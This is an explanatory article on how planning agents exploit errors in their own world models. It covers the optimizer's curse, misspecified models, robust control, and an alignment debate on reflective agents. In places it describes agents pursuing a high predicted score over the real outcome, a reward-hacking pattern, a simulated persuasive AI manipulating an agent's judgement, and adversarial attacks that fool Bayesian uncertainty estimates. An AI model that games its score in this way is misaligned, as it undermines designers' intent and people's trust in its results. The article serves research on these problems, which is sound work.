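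This is only weak evidence that such planners avoid exploitation. The planner searched very little, evaluating its model 75 times per decision, compared with 120,000 times for an older planner in the same tests. This version of Dream-MPC also averaged only 147 of a possible 1,000 points on the task, and a model can predict a poor result accurately. Spieler and Behnke caution that models of other tasks may be less accurate.

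Testing plans in reality corrects the model only for situations the agent reaches. On a task with a running robot dog, Spieler and Behnke tested value networks from an agent that had trained without a planner. When a much stronger policy controlled the dog, these networks greatly underestimated its returns and predicted nearly the same value for every episode. Networks from an agent that had trained with a planner that samples hundreds of action sequences made much smaller errors, which Spieler and Behnke attribute to wider exploration. An agent that underrates a good plan and never tries it gets no evidence of the mistake, so some wrong beliefs can survive any amount of practice.

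### Uncertainty as an attraction

Uncertainty can count in a plan's favour, because an agent can learn something by trying an unfamiliar plan. Jin and colleagues note that their uncertainty penalty is the exploration bonus that other algorithms use, with the sign reversed.

Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause, in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, show what can go wrong without such a bonus. Their agent had to swing a pendulum upright, with a reward only near the top and a cost for using the motor. Planners that averaged over their uncertainty succeeded when the motor was free. When it was costly, the uncertain reward didn't seem worth the effort, so they left the pendulum hanging and learned nothing more. (Unlike a full Bayes-adaptive planner, they gave no credit for what a swing might teach them.)

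Curi and colleagues' method, H-UCRL, solved the task reliably by planning as if the agent could choose how its uncertainty turned out:

next situation = μ(s, a) + β · σ(s, a) · η, with η between −1 and 1

Here μ is the model's average prediction, σ is its epistemic uncertainty and β sets how wide a range to consider. The planner picks η along with the action, so it finds the best outcome that the data don't rule out. It overestimates its plans by design, so results should often fall short of its predictions. Each shortfall narrows the range of plausible outcomes, and in this setting it uses up only one attempt, because the pendulum returns to its starting position after every episode.

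Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *COPlanner*, use uncertainty both ways in one agent. Before each step, the agent proposes several actions, simulates a few steps after each one, and scores them by

total predicted reward + α · total disagreement within the ensemble

When the agent practises inside its model, α is negative, so it avoids situations where false successes could mislead the policy. When it acts in the real environment, α is positive, so it seeks out plans that look both rewarding and uncertain. It doesn't explore everything, because a robot could spend a long time learning all the ways it can fall over.

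According to Wang and colleagues, adding COPlanner to existing methods nearly doubled what they learned from a given amount of real experience. It also raised performance by 16.9% and 32.8% on two sets of simulated tasks in which the agent reads its own joint positions, and by 9.6% on tasks where it sees only images. A planner can therefore use the same estimate of uncertainty to avoid uncertain actions inside its model, where mistakes would produce false data, and to seek them out in the real environment, where even mistakes produce true data.

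### Failures that teach nothing, or come too late

An agent can correct its model by trial and error only if it survives the failure, notices it, and gets another chance in a similar situation. Simulated robots meet all three conditions, because they start again after a fall, their score records it, and the next attempt is much like the last.

Some failures never appear in the data. If a delivery robot's reward counts parcels delivered but not parcels damaged, rough handling is recorded as success, and more practice makes the robot more confident in it. Rare failures can take many attempts to show up, and an agent that makes a decision only once doesn't get those attempts. When consequences take years to appear, as with a bridge design, many more plans may go ahead before the first result is known.

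Failures that the agent can't survive are the most serious problem for exploration. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2021) study agents whose performance is certain to approach the best possible in any computable environment. Such an agent can never stop experimenting, because an action that has always looked bad might lead to something better. If one of those actions is fatal, the agent will eventually try it. Given an assumption about the true environment, they prove that the agent will be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids this result by assuming that an agent can recover from any mistake.

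Engineers can reduce the danger by testing actions in the model first. Frauenknecht and colleagues describe a safety filter, Dyna-SAuR, that simulates an action's consequences and replaces the action with the closest one that avoids both known failures and regions where the model is uncertain. The filter led to roughly a hundredth as many failures as methods that only keep expected failures within a set limit. However, it offers no strict guarantee of safety, and someone has to define in advance what counts as a failure.

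Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, try to do without that definition. Their idealised agent keeps a set of its most probable models and picks the policy with the best worst case:

choose π to maximise the lowest Jₘ(π) among the models m in the set

If a plan would cause something that has never happened before, no past observation can rule out a model in which the result is terrible. If the agent considers a large enough set of models, the set will include that one, and a pessimistic agent will give the plan a low score. Under an assumption about the models the agent considers, Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause an unprecedented event of the kind its designers worry about, even if they can't specify the event precisely.

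An agent this cautious would learn little on its own, so it can hand control to a mentor, such as a human or a policy already known to be safe. It eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. Cohen and Hutter's agent is a mathematical ideal that ignores limits on computing power, and the proof does not guarantee that it will outperform its mentor.

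## When the agent's uncertainty estimate is itself wrong

Averaging over models, penalising uncertain plans and asking a mentor for help all depend on the agent recognising where its knowledge is poor. The agent has to estimate this from limited data, so it will overestimate its uncertainty about some plans and underestimate it about others. Overestimating makes it mark a plan down and probably pass it over, while underestimating makes it accept an inflated prediction, which moves the plan up the ranking. A search for the best plan will therefore tend to pick plans the agent is overconfident about.

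Goodhart's curse is AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for the optimizer's curse combined with Goodhart's law. In Arbital's article on the subject, Yudkowsky argues that if the prior or the noise estimates behind the Bayesian correction have a large flaw somewhere, a search over a very wide range of plans can be expected to find the flaw and magnify its effect.

### Overconfidence about a few plans

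The earlier example had 100 familiar plans with a noise of 1 and 100 unfamiliar plans with a noise of 3. An agent that wrongly believes the noise is 1 for every plan applies Bayes' rule correctly to that belief and halves all its estimates. Its highest estimate for a familiar plan falls from 3.5 to 1.8, which is correct, but its highest estimate for an unfamiliar plan falls from 7.9 to only about 4.0. The agent therefore nearly always chooses the unfamiliar plan and gets about 0.8, when it could have had about 1.8 from the familiar one.

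A smaller error might do little harm. On average, the best unfamiliar plan outranks the best familiar one only if the agent estimates the noise of the unfamiliar plans at less than about 1.9. An agent that is roughly right about its uncertainty will therefore usually choose well here. This supports the view that careful handling of uncertainty is enough.

That conclusion is less secure if the agent is badly wrong about just a few plans. Suppose it knows the noise of 195 plans but mistakes five unfamiliar plans for familiar ones. It then chooses one of those five about half the time, expecting a payoff of about 2.7 and getting about 0.5. This lowers its average payoff from 1.8 to about 1.2. If the agent searches ten times as many plans of every kind, it chooses one of the 50 misjudged plans about 97% of the time, and its average payoff falls to about 0.8. With correct beliefs, the wider search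 would have raised its average payoff from 1.8 to 2.3.

### When none of the agent's models is true

An agent can also be overconfident because every model it considers is wrong. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) gives a simple example. An agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out, and each bet wins or loses 1 point. The coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the agent considers only two models, one in which the chance of heads is 90% and one in which it is 40%. At first it thinks they are equally likely.

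After 100 tosses with 60 heads, Bayes' rule gives odds of about ten billion to one in favour of the 40% model, so the agent bets on tails every time. It expects to gain 0.2 points per bet but loses 0.2 on average, so it would have done better not to bet. By the usual measure the agent has almost no epistemic uncertainty left, and further tosses only make it more confident. Bayes' rule compares the agent's models with one another but doesn't test whether the best of them is accurate.

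The zero-disappointment result needs a correct prior. People often replace this requirement with a weaker assumption called realizability, which says that at least one of the agent's hypotheses is true. In the online essay *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, AI alignment researcher Abram Demski considers even this unrealistic, because an agent is a small part of the world and the world is more complicated than any probability distribution the agent can work with. Without realizability, an agent's beliefs may stay biased no matter how much it observes, or may never settle.

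Demski writes about agents that are uncertain about their goals, so the argument has to be adapted to world models. The point about realizability applies fully, since a neural network that predicts a robot's movements is simpler than the robot and its surroundings. Demski also argues that averaging gives an agent only a weak reason to hedge. Suppose returns range from 0 to 100 and the agent gives the true model a probability of 40%. A plan that earns 0 under the true model and 100 under all the others averages 60, so it beats a plan that earns 100 under the true model and 0 under the others, which averages 40. This applies to world models too, but choosing the first plan isn't necessarily a mistake. If the 40% is right, that plan has the higher expected return, even though it earns 0 in this case.

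Other parts of the discussion apply only to goals. Demski doubts that people's preferences correspond to any true utility function, whereas a world model has a real environment to match. One commenter, however, defends the Bayesian approach by proposing to define the desired goal through a procedure that guarantees it is among the agent's hypotheses. Designers can't guarantee that the correct world model is among them in the same way, because they can't define how the world works.

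A wrong model can still be useful if its errors have little effect on the agent's decisions. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (2026), a paper on a standard problem in control engineering, explains why a learner can't rely on this. If the true system isn't among the models the learner considers, it settles on the one that best fits its data. The remaining error may be in a direction that strongly affects control performance, and the fitting process does nothing to prevent this.

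### Calibration and further inquiry

In the coin example, an agent that kept a record would notice that bets it rated 60% likely to win were winning only 40% of the time, and could correct its predictions. Demski accepts that this method, called calibrated learning, deals with much of the problem. For example, if plans with a predicted value above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average, a calibrated learner would lower its estimates for such plans. To do this, the agent doesn't need a true model or an explanation of why its predictions were too high.

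Calibration also works quickly when the agent's errors are large and it acts often. In the example with 200 plans, the agent that assumes a noise of 1 expects its chosen plan to be worth 4.0, give or take 0.7, but gets about 0.8. A few such results would give it strong evidence that something was wrong with its estimates. This kind of correction is easier for world models than for uncertain goals, because the agent can usually observe how a plan turned out.

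But calibration can correct only the kinds of error that an agent has encountered often enough. Demski points out that extreme values the agent has rarely seen remain a concern, and a powerful search tends to look for extreme values. After the agent lowers its predictions above 0.99, the plans it ranks highest will have predictions of about 0.989, and those may be wrong for a different reason. Each correction can therefore expose another group of overrated plans. An agent that repeats similar decisions many times may run out of serious errors to find, but one that makes a few large and unusual decisions could keep encountering new ones.

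A commenter on Demski's essay replies that a well-calibrated agent would recognise an unusual plan as unusual and start by assuming it is about as good as the average unusual plan. The agent would need considerable evidence to rate the plan higher. It would also see the value of finding out more, which in Demski's setting would mean asking a human overseer. An agent that is uncertain about the world could run an experiment.

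For example, suppose a plan earns 20 points under most of the agent's models but loses 100 under the rest, which have a combined probability of 10%. A safe alternative earns 5. The plan earns 8 points on average. If the agent could first run a test that showed which models were right, it would average 18.5, so it should be willing to give up as many as 10.5 points to run the test. One plausible prediction of a large loss can be enough to make a test worthwhile, even if the plan does well under most models.

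The agent calculates the value of a test from its own beliefs. If it puts the probability of the bad outcome at 0.1% when the true probability is 10%, it will value the test at only about 0.1 points and probably skip it. An agent that is overconfident about a plan will therefore also underestimate the need to investigate it.

Demski replies that inquiry has diminishing returns. An agent can't spend unlimited resources resolving every doubt, and the available evidence may not distinguish between the remaining hypotheses. The agent will then search hard for the plan with the best average score across those hypotheses. The commenter had expected the best plans to be ordinary ones that score well under every hypothesis. Demski answers that there are far more unusual plans than ordinary ones, and that their scores differ more between hypotheses. Some unusual plan may therefore score extremely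 well under most of the hypotheses and terribly under one, and still have the best average.

The commenter also suggests that the agent try to invent a new hypothesis that fits all the data but in which the plan ends in disaster. If such a hypothesis exists and is true, the commenter argues, an agent that can't think of it "probably [isn't] super smart". It is reasonable to expect this ability of an advanced agent, and it would partly make up for missing hypotheses. But the agent would still have to decide how much weight to give the invented hypothesis, since a sufficiently imaginative agent could invent a disaster for nearly any plan.

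### Testing ensembles and Bayesian networks

Experiments can test how often current methods miss their own errors. In *Selective Dyna-style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity*, Abbas, Sokota and colleagues (2020) studied world models that were too small for their task. In the task, Acrobot, the agent swings a simulated gymnast on a high bar. Planning with a network of 64 or 128 hidden units could speed up learning, but planning with one of 4 or 16 units could damage it severely.

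Abbas and colleagues then let the planner rely less on long rollouts when its uncertainty was high. When they measured uncertainty by the disagreement within an ensemble of small networks, the planner did well at first, but its performance consistently collapsed later in training. They attribute this to the networks converging on similar wrong answers, which disagreement can't reveal.

Abbas and colleagues got better results by training each network to predict the size of its own errors, which is the usual way to estimate randomness in the world. Acrobot has no randomness, so this measure instead captured errors that the networks could not avoid. With it, even the planner with 4 hidden units avoided the collapse and learned faster than an agent with no model. Combining the two measures tracked the true error best. The tiny networks make this an artificial test, but it shows that an agent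 can detect some kinds of misspecification by looking at the size of its past errors as well as at disagreement.

Larger networks don't entirely remove the problem. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) point out in *Position* that even a network flexible enough to represent the truth has systematic errors, because its data are finite and training methods favour simple answers. They trained an ensemble on a curve that wiggled rapidly on one side, where there was almost no noise. The networks missed the wiggles in the same way, so the ensemble estimated high noise and low epistemic uncertainty there, when the opposite was true.

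A planner that mistook a systematic error for randomness would underestimate how much the error builds up over a long rollout and would place little value on gathering more data.

Jiménez and colleagues also found that a typical ensemble underestimates how much its predictions would change with a different training sample. Its members start from different random weights but learn from the same data, so their disagreement doesn't capture this variation. The researchers drew 20 datasets from the same source and trained 10 networks on each. The predictions varied more across these 200 networks than within an ordinary ensemble. Every other method they tested also underestimated the variation. They recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds. Underestimating uncertainty makes a search more likely to find overrated plans.

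Tests on data unlike the training data give a mixed picture:

- *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) compares methods on seven engineering datasets. On familiar data, the ranges predicted by Bayesian networks and ensembles contained the true value about 96% of the time. Coverage fell under a mild shift and collapsed under a severe one, where no method that had to answer every question kept its stated coverage.
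- *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) reports better results for ensembles. They beat a single network and two cheaper alternatives on image recognition, on both familiar and heavily corrupted images. On the corrupted images, though, the ensemble was right only 57.5% of the time, and its stated confidence was off by about 21 percentage points on average.
- *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) finds that for networks that process graphs, such as links between users, ensembles add little to the uncertainty estimates of a single model, with or without a shift.

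Nobody chose the data in these tests to fool the model. A planner's search is more like a deliberate attack, in which someone adjusts an image slightly, over and over, until a network misclassifies it. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) tested whether Bayesian networks would at least assign high uncertainty to such images. They mixed altered and unaltered images of handwritten digits, discarded those the network was most uncertain about, and measured its accuracy on the rest, averaged over different cut-offs. A perfect filter would score about 87.5%, a random one about 50% and the worst possible one 12.5%.

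| Method for approximating the posterior | One-step attack | 40-step attack | Longer attack that also lowers uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 86.7 | 63.2 | 60.2 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 83.3 | 24.6 | 27.3 |
| Parameter-space variational inference | 75.0 | 35.3 | 20.3 |
| Function-space variational inference | 88.5 | 38.8 | 17.5 |

The uncertainty estimates worked well against the one-step attack, but three of the four methods did worse than chance against the 40-step attack, which means that the networks were often more certain about the altered images than about the real ones. The one-step attack also fooled the networks less often, but that explains only part of the difference. The 40-step attack was designed only to cause wrong answers, not to lower the network's uncertainty. A planner that searches only for high predicted returns might likewise find errors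 that it is confident about.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the method closest to an exact posterior, performed best. Feng and colleagues describe all four methods as failing, including this one. However, it beat a random filter on the digits, though not on pictures of clothing. This suggests that a better posterior makes errors harder to exploit. In practice, the method works only for networks with up to a few hundred thousand parameters, far fewer than large world models have.

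*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) presents attacks on a model's uncertainty estimates. Small changes to unfamiliar images nearly eliminated the difference in uncertainty between them and familiar ones. Making the network too confident was harder than making it too uncertain, which is mildly reassuring because search exploits overconfidence.

The comparison with planning has limits. The attackers could change every pixel independently, and according to a comment on the Arbital article, such attacks need an input with many dimensions. A robot with six motors that plans 15 steps ahead chooses only 90 numbers, and it can reach only the situations those actions lead to. An agent that writes software or designs molecules has many more choices.

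### Wrong beliefs that survive experience

Economists have studied what happens in the long run when an agent with wrong models keeps acting and learning. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define a stable outcome by two conditions. The agent's behaviour must be the best available given its beliefs, and its beliefs must be concentrated on the models that best fit the data this behaviour produces. In the case of a single agent, the best-fitting models m are those that minimise

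Σₐ σ(a) · E[ln (P(y | a) / Pₘ(y | a))]

Here σ(a) is the share of the time the agent takes action a, P(y | a) is the true probability of outcome y after that action, and Pₘ(y | a) is the probability under model m. The expectation is the average over true outcomes. An action the agent never takes has a share of zero, so a model can be completely wrong about it without fitting the data any worse. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the agent's behaviour converges, it converges to an equilibrium of this kind.

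In one of their examples, for which Lanzani supplies numbers, a worker doesn't understand progressive taxes and believes that the rate is the same at every income. The worker can earn 1 unit of income with no effort, or 2 units with an effort that costs 0.4. The average tax rate is 25% on the lower income and 50% on the higher one, so after tax and effort the lower income is worth 0.75 and the higher one 0.6. A worker who starts with the lower income sees a rate of 25%, expects the higher income to be worth 1.1, and so switches. The worker then sees a rate of 50% and concludes that the lower income would be worth only 0.5.

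The worker is disappointed at first, as usual when an agent exploits its model. After that, the higher income is worth 0.6 on average, as predicted, so nothing seems wrong. The ranking is still wrong, and more experience with the higher income won't correct it.

In other cases the agent never settles on one option. Esponda and Pouzo describe a firm that sells an average of 34 units at a price of 2, or 2 units at a price of 10. It believes that sales fall with price along a straight line, but it considers only lines that are too flat. When it charges 2, its best-fitting line predicts 10 sales at the higher price, for a revenue of 100, compared with 68 at the lower price. When it tries the higher price, it earns about 20, and the new data make the lower price look better again. In equilibrium, it charges the higher price one time in 36, so it keeps returning to an overrated option but loses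 only about 2% of its revenue. If the overrated option could ruin the firm, trying it even that often would be disastrous.

*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) works out when each of these patterns occurs for an agent that uses Thompson sampling. Before each decision, such an agent draws one model at random from its posterior and acts as if that model were true. Suppose it has two models that recommend different actions. If each action produces data that favour the model recommending it, the agent eventually becomes certain of one model, and which one can depend on chance early results. If each action produces data that favour the other model, the agent switches between them forever. If the same model fits better whichever action the agent takes, the agent settles on that model, which may still recommend the wrong action.

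In the bad cases, the agent's total loss grows in proportion to the number of decisions it makes. The random draws make it try different actions, but they can't help it find a true model that isn't on its list. Dai and colleagues also show that, under fairly symmetric conditions, an agent with many models is more likely to settle on one or a few of them than to keep switching among them all.

These examples are much simpler than a robot's world model. *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2015) extends the theory to agents that learn how their actions change the situation, which is what a world model predicts. It also defines a stricter kind of equilibrium that must still hold when the agent experiments a little. Occasional experiments would help the worker only if the worker's models allowed for a tax rate that rises with income.

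### Agents that allow for a missing model

An agent might suspect that all its models are wrong and act more cautiously because of it. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed a way to do this, known as robust control. The agent takes its model as a starting point, then imagines an opponent who can change the probabilities to make the agent's plan turn out badly. The opponent pays a price for each change, and the price rises as the new probabilities move further from the model. Lanzani applies this to an agent with several models and averages the results:

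value of action a = Σ_q μ(q) · min_p { E_p[u(a)] + R(p, q) / λ }

Here μ(q) is the probability of model q, and p is the opponent's altered version of it. E_p[u(a)] is the expected payoff of the action under the altered version, and R(p, q) measures how far p is from q. λ sets how worried the agent is. When λ is close to zero, the penalty for altering q is so large that the agent behaves like an ordinary Bayesian. When λ is very large, the agent plans for the worst case. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020) calls the altered versions a "protective belt" because the agent doesn't believe in them as explanations and uses them only to test its decisions.

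This can stop the agent from losing money in the coin example, even though it still doesn't know the real probability. Suppose the agent has become certain that the chance of heads is 40%. If λ is above about 0.41, the opponent can raise the chance of heads enough to make a bet on tails look worse than not betting. At that threshold, the opponent's preferred chance of heads is 60%, which happens to be the true value.

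A fixed level of worry would make the agent too cautious when its models are good. Lanzani therefore lets λ depend on how well they have explained the data:

λ = (average shortfall in fit per observation) / c

The shortfall compares the agent's best model with the best explanation from a much wider set, and c is a constant. In the coin example the shortfall is about 0.08 per toss, so any c below 0.2 makes the agent decline to bet. If one of its models were true, the shortfall would shrink towards zero and the agent would end up making the best bet. Lanzani proves that, for a suitable c, such an agent does almost as well in the long run as its safest option guarantees, and almost as well as possible if one of its models is true. An ordinary Bayesian can fall short of the first standard, and an agent that always plans for the worst case can fall short of the second.

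The right value of c depends on the problem, and the proof assumes that the same model fits best whichever action the agent takes. The agent's worry can also rise and fall in a cycle. While it takes a cautious action that its models explain well, it becomes less worried and eventually tries something bolder. If its models explain the results badly, it returns to the cautious action. A planner that behaved this way would repeatedly try overrated plans, becoming more careful for a while after each failure.

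The agent doubts its models only if they fail to explain data it has already seen. Lanzani's method can reduce the worker's mistake about taxes, but only if the year-to-year variation in tax bills differs from what the worker expects. If the variation also matches, the wrong model fits perfectly and the worker has no reason to doubt it. Similarly, a world model that predicts familiar situations perfectly would give the agent no warning about a plan unlike anything it has tried.

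## Agents that reason about flaws in their own planning

An agent may know that some of its estimates are wrong without knowing which ones. A reflective agent uses this knowledge to consider how reliable its way of choosing plans is, as well as to evaluate the plans themselves. In an online debate that began in 2022, some AI alignment researchers argued that a reflective agent would avoid the worst effects of the optimizer's curse even if its model had flaws. It would foresee that searching all possible plans for the highest score will probably turn up a plan whose score is badly wrong, and it wouldn't search that way because it wants good results.

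### Judging the search as well as the plans

A simple planner estimates what would happen if it carried out plan A, then plan B, and so on. It never estimates what would happen if it always carried out whichever plan scored highest. A homeowner who needs a new roof might well consider what would happen if they always took the lowest quote. If fifty builders send quotes, the lowest probably comes from someone who forgot part of the job, and the homeowner can know this without knowing what the builder forgot. Getting quotes from three builders the neighbours recommend may lead to a better roof than taking the cheapest of fifty.

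A planner normally compares plans by their predicted returns. A reflective agent also compares search methods, by the real returns of the plans they tend to pick:

value of a method = E[J(plan the method picks)]

When a planner checks additional plans, the predicted return of the plan it picks can't fall, but the actual return can. In the earlier example, the agent that mistook five unfamiliar plans for familiar ones averaged an actual return of 1.2 when it searched 200 plans and 0.8 when it searched 2,000. If it knew this about itself, it would stop at 200 even if further search took no time or compute.

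The agent could do better still by changing its estimates. Suppose it knows that about one in 20 of the plans it considers familiar is really unfamiliar, but not which ones. An estimate of 5 is very rare for a familiar plan but fairly ordinary for an unfamiliar one, so a plan with that estimate is probably misjudged. By Bayes' rule, a plan with an estimate of 5 is worth about 1.0 on average, while one with an estimate of 3 is worth about 1.4. The agent therefore skips the plans with the highest estimates and picks one with an estimate near 3.7.

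| What the agent knows about its mistakes | Average payoff, 200 plans | Average payoff, 2,000 plans |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| How common they are, but not where | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Exactly where they are | 1.8 | 2.3 |

An agent only needs to know how common its mistakes are for further search to become useful again. This supports the claim that self-knowledge protects an agent, but it also changes when an agent should limit its search. An agent that can apply what it knows about itself to each estimate has no reason to avoid considering more plans, apart from the time this takes. Limiting search makes sense for an agent that can't correct its estimates, for instance because they come from a fixed neural network.

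It also makes sense if thinking about a plan could damage the agent's judgement. In an extreme example from the debate, a plan involves simulating a highly persuasive AI, which talks the agent into approving the plan while the agent is still considering it. A later correction would not help, because the agent would no longer want to apply it.

An agent that restricts its search without correcting its estimates has inconsistent beliefs. It may give its top plan a score of 100 and also believe that whichever plan scores highest will probably turn out badly. To be consistent, it has to revise one of these judgements. If it trusts its belief about top-scoring plans, it should lower the score.

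The agent also has to learn how common its mistakes are. As with calibration, it can learn this from past plans only for the kinds of plan it has tried often enough.

### Wanting an outcome and wanting a high score

The argument depends on what the agent wants. Two delivery robots might share a world model that mistakenly counts a parcel twice if the robot circles the block before handing it over. One robot wants to deliver parcels and uses the model's predictions as evidence about which plans will do that. The other wants to find the plan with the highest predicted number of deliveries. If both discover the bug, the first stops trusting predictions about circling the block, while the second starts circling the block and has reason to look for similar bugs in the model.

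The first robot's goal is a high J(π), which it estimates with Ĵ(π), while the second robot's goal is a high Ĵ(π) itself. For the second robot, model exploitation isn't a mistake, and thinking harder about its own planning would only make it better at exploiting the model.

The researchers who began the debate illustrate the distinction with a schoolchild whose mother wants him to work hard. In one version, the child comes to care about working hard, and in the other, about choosing plans that his mother would rate as hard work. The two behave alike at first. As the second child grows cleverer, he notices quirks in his model of his mother's judgement and picks plans that exploit them, until his plans have nothing to do with work. The first child has no reason to look for such plans, because they wouldn't involve working hard.

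A person can use ratings to choose without being like the second child. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend a day with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun has compared ratings, but wants the day to be fun, and would pick another outing if the first began to look dull on reflection. The distinction also applies when the score is a purely mathematical function of the plan, with no physical device to tamper with. An agent that wants a high score will still look for plans that the function rates too highly.

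Critics replied that this only moves the problem. Suppose a designer who wants diamonds builds an agent to want them too, but the agent's idea of a diamond is slightly different. The agent may then fill a warehouse with something the designer considers worthless. The designer would say the agent had exploited an error, but nothing in the agent's reasoning would stop it, because by its own standards it has found an excellent way to make diamonds.

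This objection is strong when the error is in the agent's goal and much weaker when the error is in its world model. An agent that wants a bridge that stands has failed by its own standards if the bridge falls down. Any agent whose goal concerns real outcomes therefore has a motive to find and correct its false predictions, but it has no similar motive to correct a goal that its designers consider mistaken. Much of the debate was about goals, and supporters developed the reflective argument for that subject, but it fits world models better.

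### What a policy trained inside a world model wants

The controller in the Doom experiment fits neither description well. It could not represent the difference between the real game and the imitation, so it could hardly want success in one rather than the other. But the search that produced it kept whichever candidates scored highest in the imitation, without testing them in the real game. The training process was in effect maximising Ĵ, and that selection led to exploitation without any desire on the controller's part.

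The same is true of a planner such as PETS, which runs a new search before every action. Its designers want the robot to do well in reality, but the search compares only predicted returns. In Janner and colleagues' method, real experience corrects the model between rounds of training, but within each round the search still favours whatever the current model overrates.

Supporters of the reflective argument stress that training an agent with a score doesn't necessarily make it want a high score. People can teach a simulated robot to do a backflip by rating its attempts, and the robot may simply learn to do backflips. Similarly, a policy trained on predicted returns needn't care about predictions. The difference matters a good deal for the agent's later behavior, but it doesn't prevent model exploitation, because training can select a policy that exploits the model's errors regardless of what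 the policy comes to want.

A much more capable policy might learn to reason about its own planning, but if it had trained only inside the world model, it would have learned only about the imagined world. In the Doom imitation, moving in a certain way puts out the fireballs. A policy that wanted to survive there would have learned, correctly, that this trick works, and all its experience would confirm it. It could discover the error by reflection only if it had some evidence from outside, such as attempts in the real game or the knowledge that it had trained in an imitation.

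So the reflective argument applies best to an agent that has learned about the real world in other ways and uses a world model as a tool. Such an agent can decide when to use the model, how far ahead to plan with it and how much to trust the result. In the experiments described so far, designers mostly made these decisions for the planners by setting the rollout length, the disagreement threshold or the penalty strength.

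### Selection inside a smaller set

A reflective agent that rules out some plans still picks the one with the highest estimated value from the rest, so one critic asked how this differs from an ordinary search over a shorter list. If the options are equally good and the errors in the estimates are normally distributed, cutting the list from a million plans to three removes more than four-fifths of the average overestimate, but not all of it.

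Supporters accept that some risk remains, but argue that the important question is how large it is. For example, someone deciding how to get to the shops considers two or three routes, and spends most of their effort thinking of sensible ones. A mistake might waste ten minutes. If they instead searched through every possible sequence of movements, they would be far more likely to find one that they would rate absurdly highly for no good reason.

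An example with language models shows how much the source of the candidates matters. Suppose a company wants a flattering essay and has a program that scores how positive a text is. It could ask a language model for five essays and take the most positive one, which would probably be a normal essay. Or it could search all possible texts of the same length for the highest score, which might produce the word "good" repeated several hundred times. The scoring program is equally flawed in both cases, but the language model almost never proposes a text on which the flaw matters.

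However, a planner might learn which plans to propose by practising inside its world model, in which case training has already selected for plans that exploit the model's errors before the planner makes a decision. The Doom controller computes one action at each step without comparing plans, but its behaviour is the result of a search through many thousands of simulated games. Counting the plans an agent considers when it decides can therefore badly understate how much selection produced them.

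Another critic objected to the example of the persuasive simulated AI. An agent can avoid that danger by not simulating persuasive AIs, but it can go wrong without an adversary. When it ranks ordinary plans, the ones it overrates tend to rank higher, and each of them looks like a good idea. The agent uses the same flawed model to decide which plans are suspicious, so the walking robot whose model wrongly predicts that long strides are stable would not suspect a plan that uses them.

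This is a sound objection to the claim that a reflective agent automatically avoids errors, but reflection can still help. In the table above, the agent gains from knowing roughly how many of its estimates are bad, even though it can't identify any of them. Similarly, the robot might know that its predictions about new ways of walking have often been wrong, and so begin with a few long strides near a soft mat.

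Choosing a search method also means choosing among estimates, so the optimizer's curse still applies. But an agent will probably compare only a few methods, and it can try each one on many problems and check the results, so its estimates of methods should be more accurate than its estimates of unusual plans. The exception is a method whose failures are rare and very large, because a good record is then weak evidence of how well the method works.

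### Competition from planners that search more

Some participants worried that a restrained planner would lose to an unrestrained one. If two companies have equally capable systems but one system leaves most plans unexamined, the other may find better products, strategies or designs. Designers who care about winning would then remove the restraint.

Supporters answered that exhaustive search is wasteful as well as dangerous. An agent that considers every plan has to work to find plans that mislead it, and then work more to make its judgement robust enough to reject them. They argued that an efficient agent would decide what is worth thinking about and stop when more thought no longer seemed likely to help.

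Who wins depends on how accurate the estimates are. In chess the rules give a perfect model of what each move does, so a program that searches more has an advantage if its judgement of positions is good enough. In the example with misjudged plans, an agent that searches 2,000 plans without knowing its weakness earns 0.8, and would lose to an equally ignorant agent that stops at 200 and earns 1.2. Both would lose to an agent that searches all 2,000 but knows exactly where its estimates are unreliable, and so earns 2.3. This kind of competition first favours agents that know where their estimates are unreliable, and then favours those among them that search more. It would discourage restraint most where wide searches usually find better plans and failures are rare, because an unrestrained planner could then stay ahead for a long time before its first disaster.

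A related worry is that becoming more intelligent may mean considering more options, so the problem would return as an agent improves. Supporters reply that an agent that cares about real outcomes wouldn't choose to improve itself in a way it expects to mislead it. This is reasonable if the agent can foresee the effect. But a change would look like a clear gain to the agent if it made planning much better on every problem the agent can test and worse only on a kind it has never met.

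### People who mislead themselves

Humans seem to be reflective agents, and they don't usually ruin their lives by searching for plans that trick them. Supporters treat this as evidence that ordinary reflection is enough to avoid such plans. One supporter says he cares about his brother's happiness without having a perfect definition of it, and doesn't expect that becoming wiser would lead him to make his brother miserable. He could rate a trillion ways of improving himself and adopt the highest-rated one, but he knows this would be a foolish way to decide.

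Critics replied that people fall for scams, join cults and adopt disastrous ideologies fairly often, even though they think about their own thinking. Supporters answered that most of these cases involve someone trying to deceive the victim, so they don't show what happens when an agent plans alone. The critic who raised the point accepted this for some cases but thought that many harmful belief systems began with people who sincerely searched for convincing answers to hard questions and found ones that were wrong.

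The disagreement is partly about scale. A society considers far more plans than one person does, and the most attractive ideas spread. An AI system capable enough to do the work of a society might have to search about as widely, and so might come across misleading ideas about as often, or more often if it also searched further from familiar ideas. The critic suggested working towards a systematic understanding of sound reasoning, so that an agent could examine any idea safely or at least recognise the kinds that are dangerous to examine.

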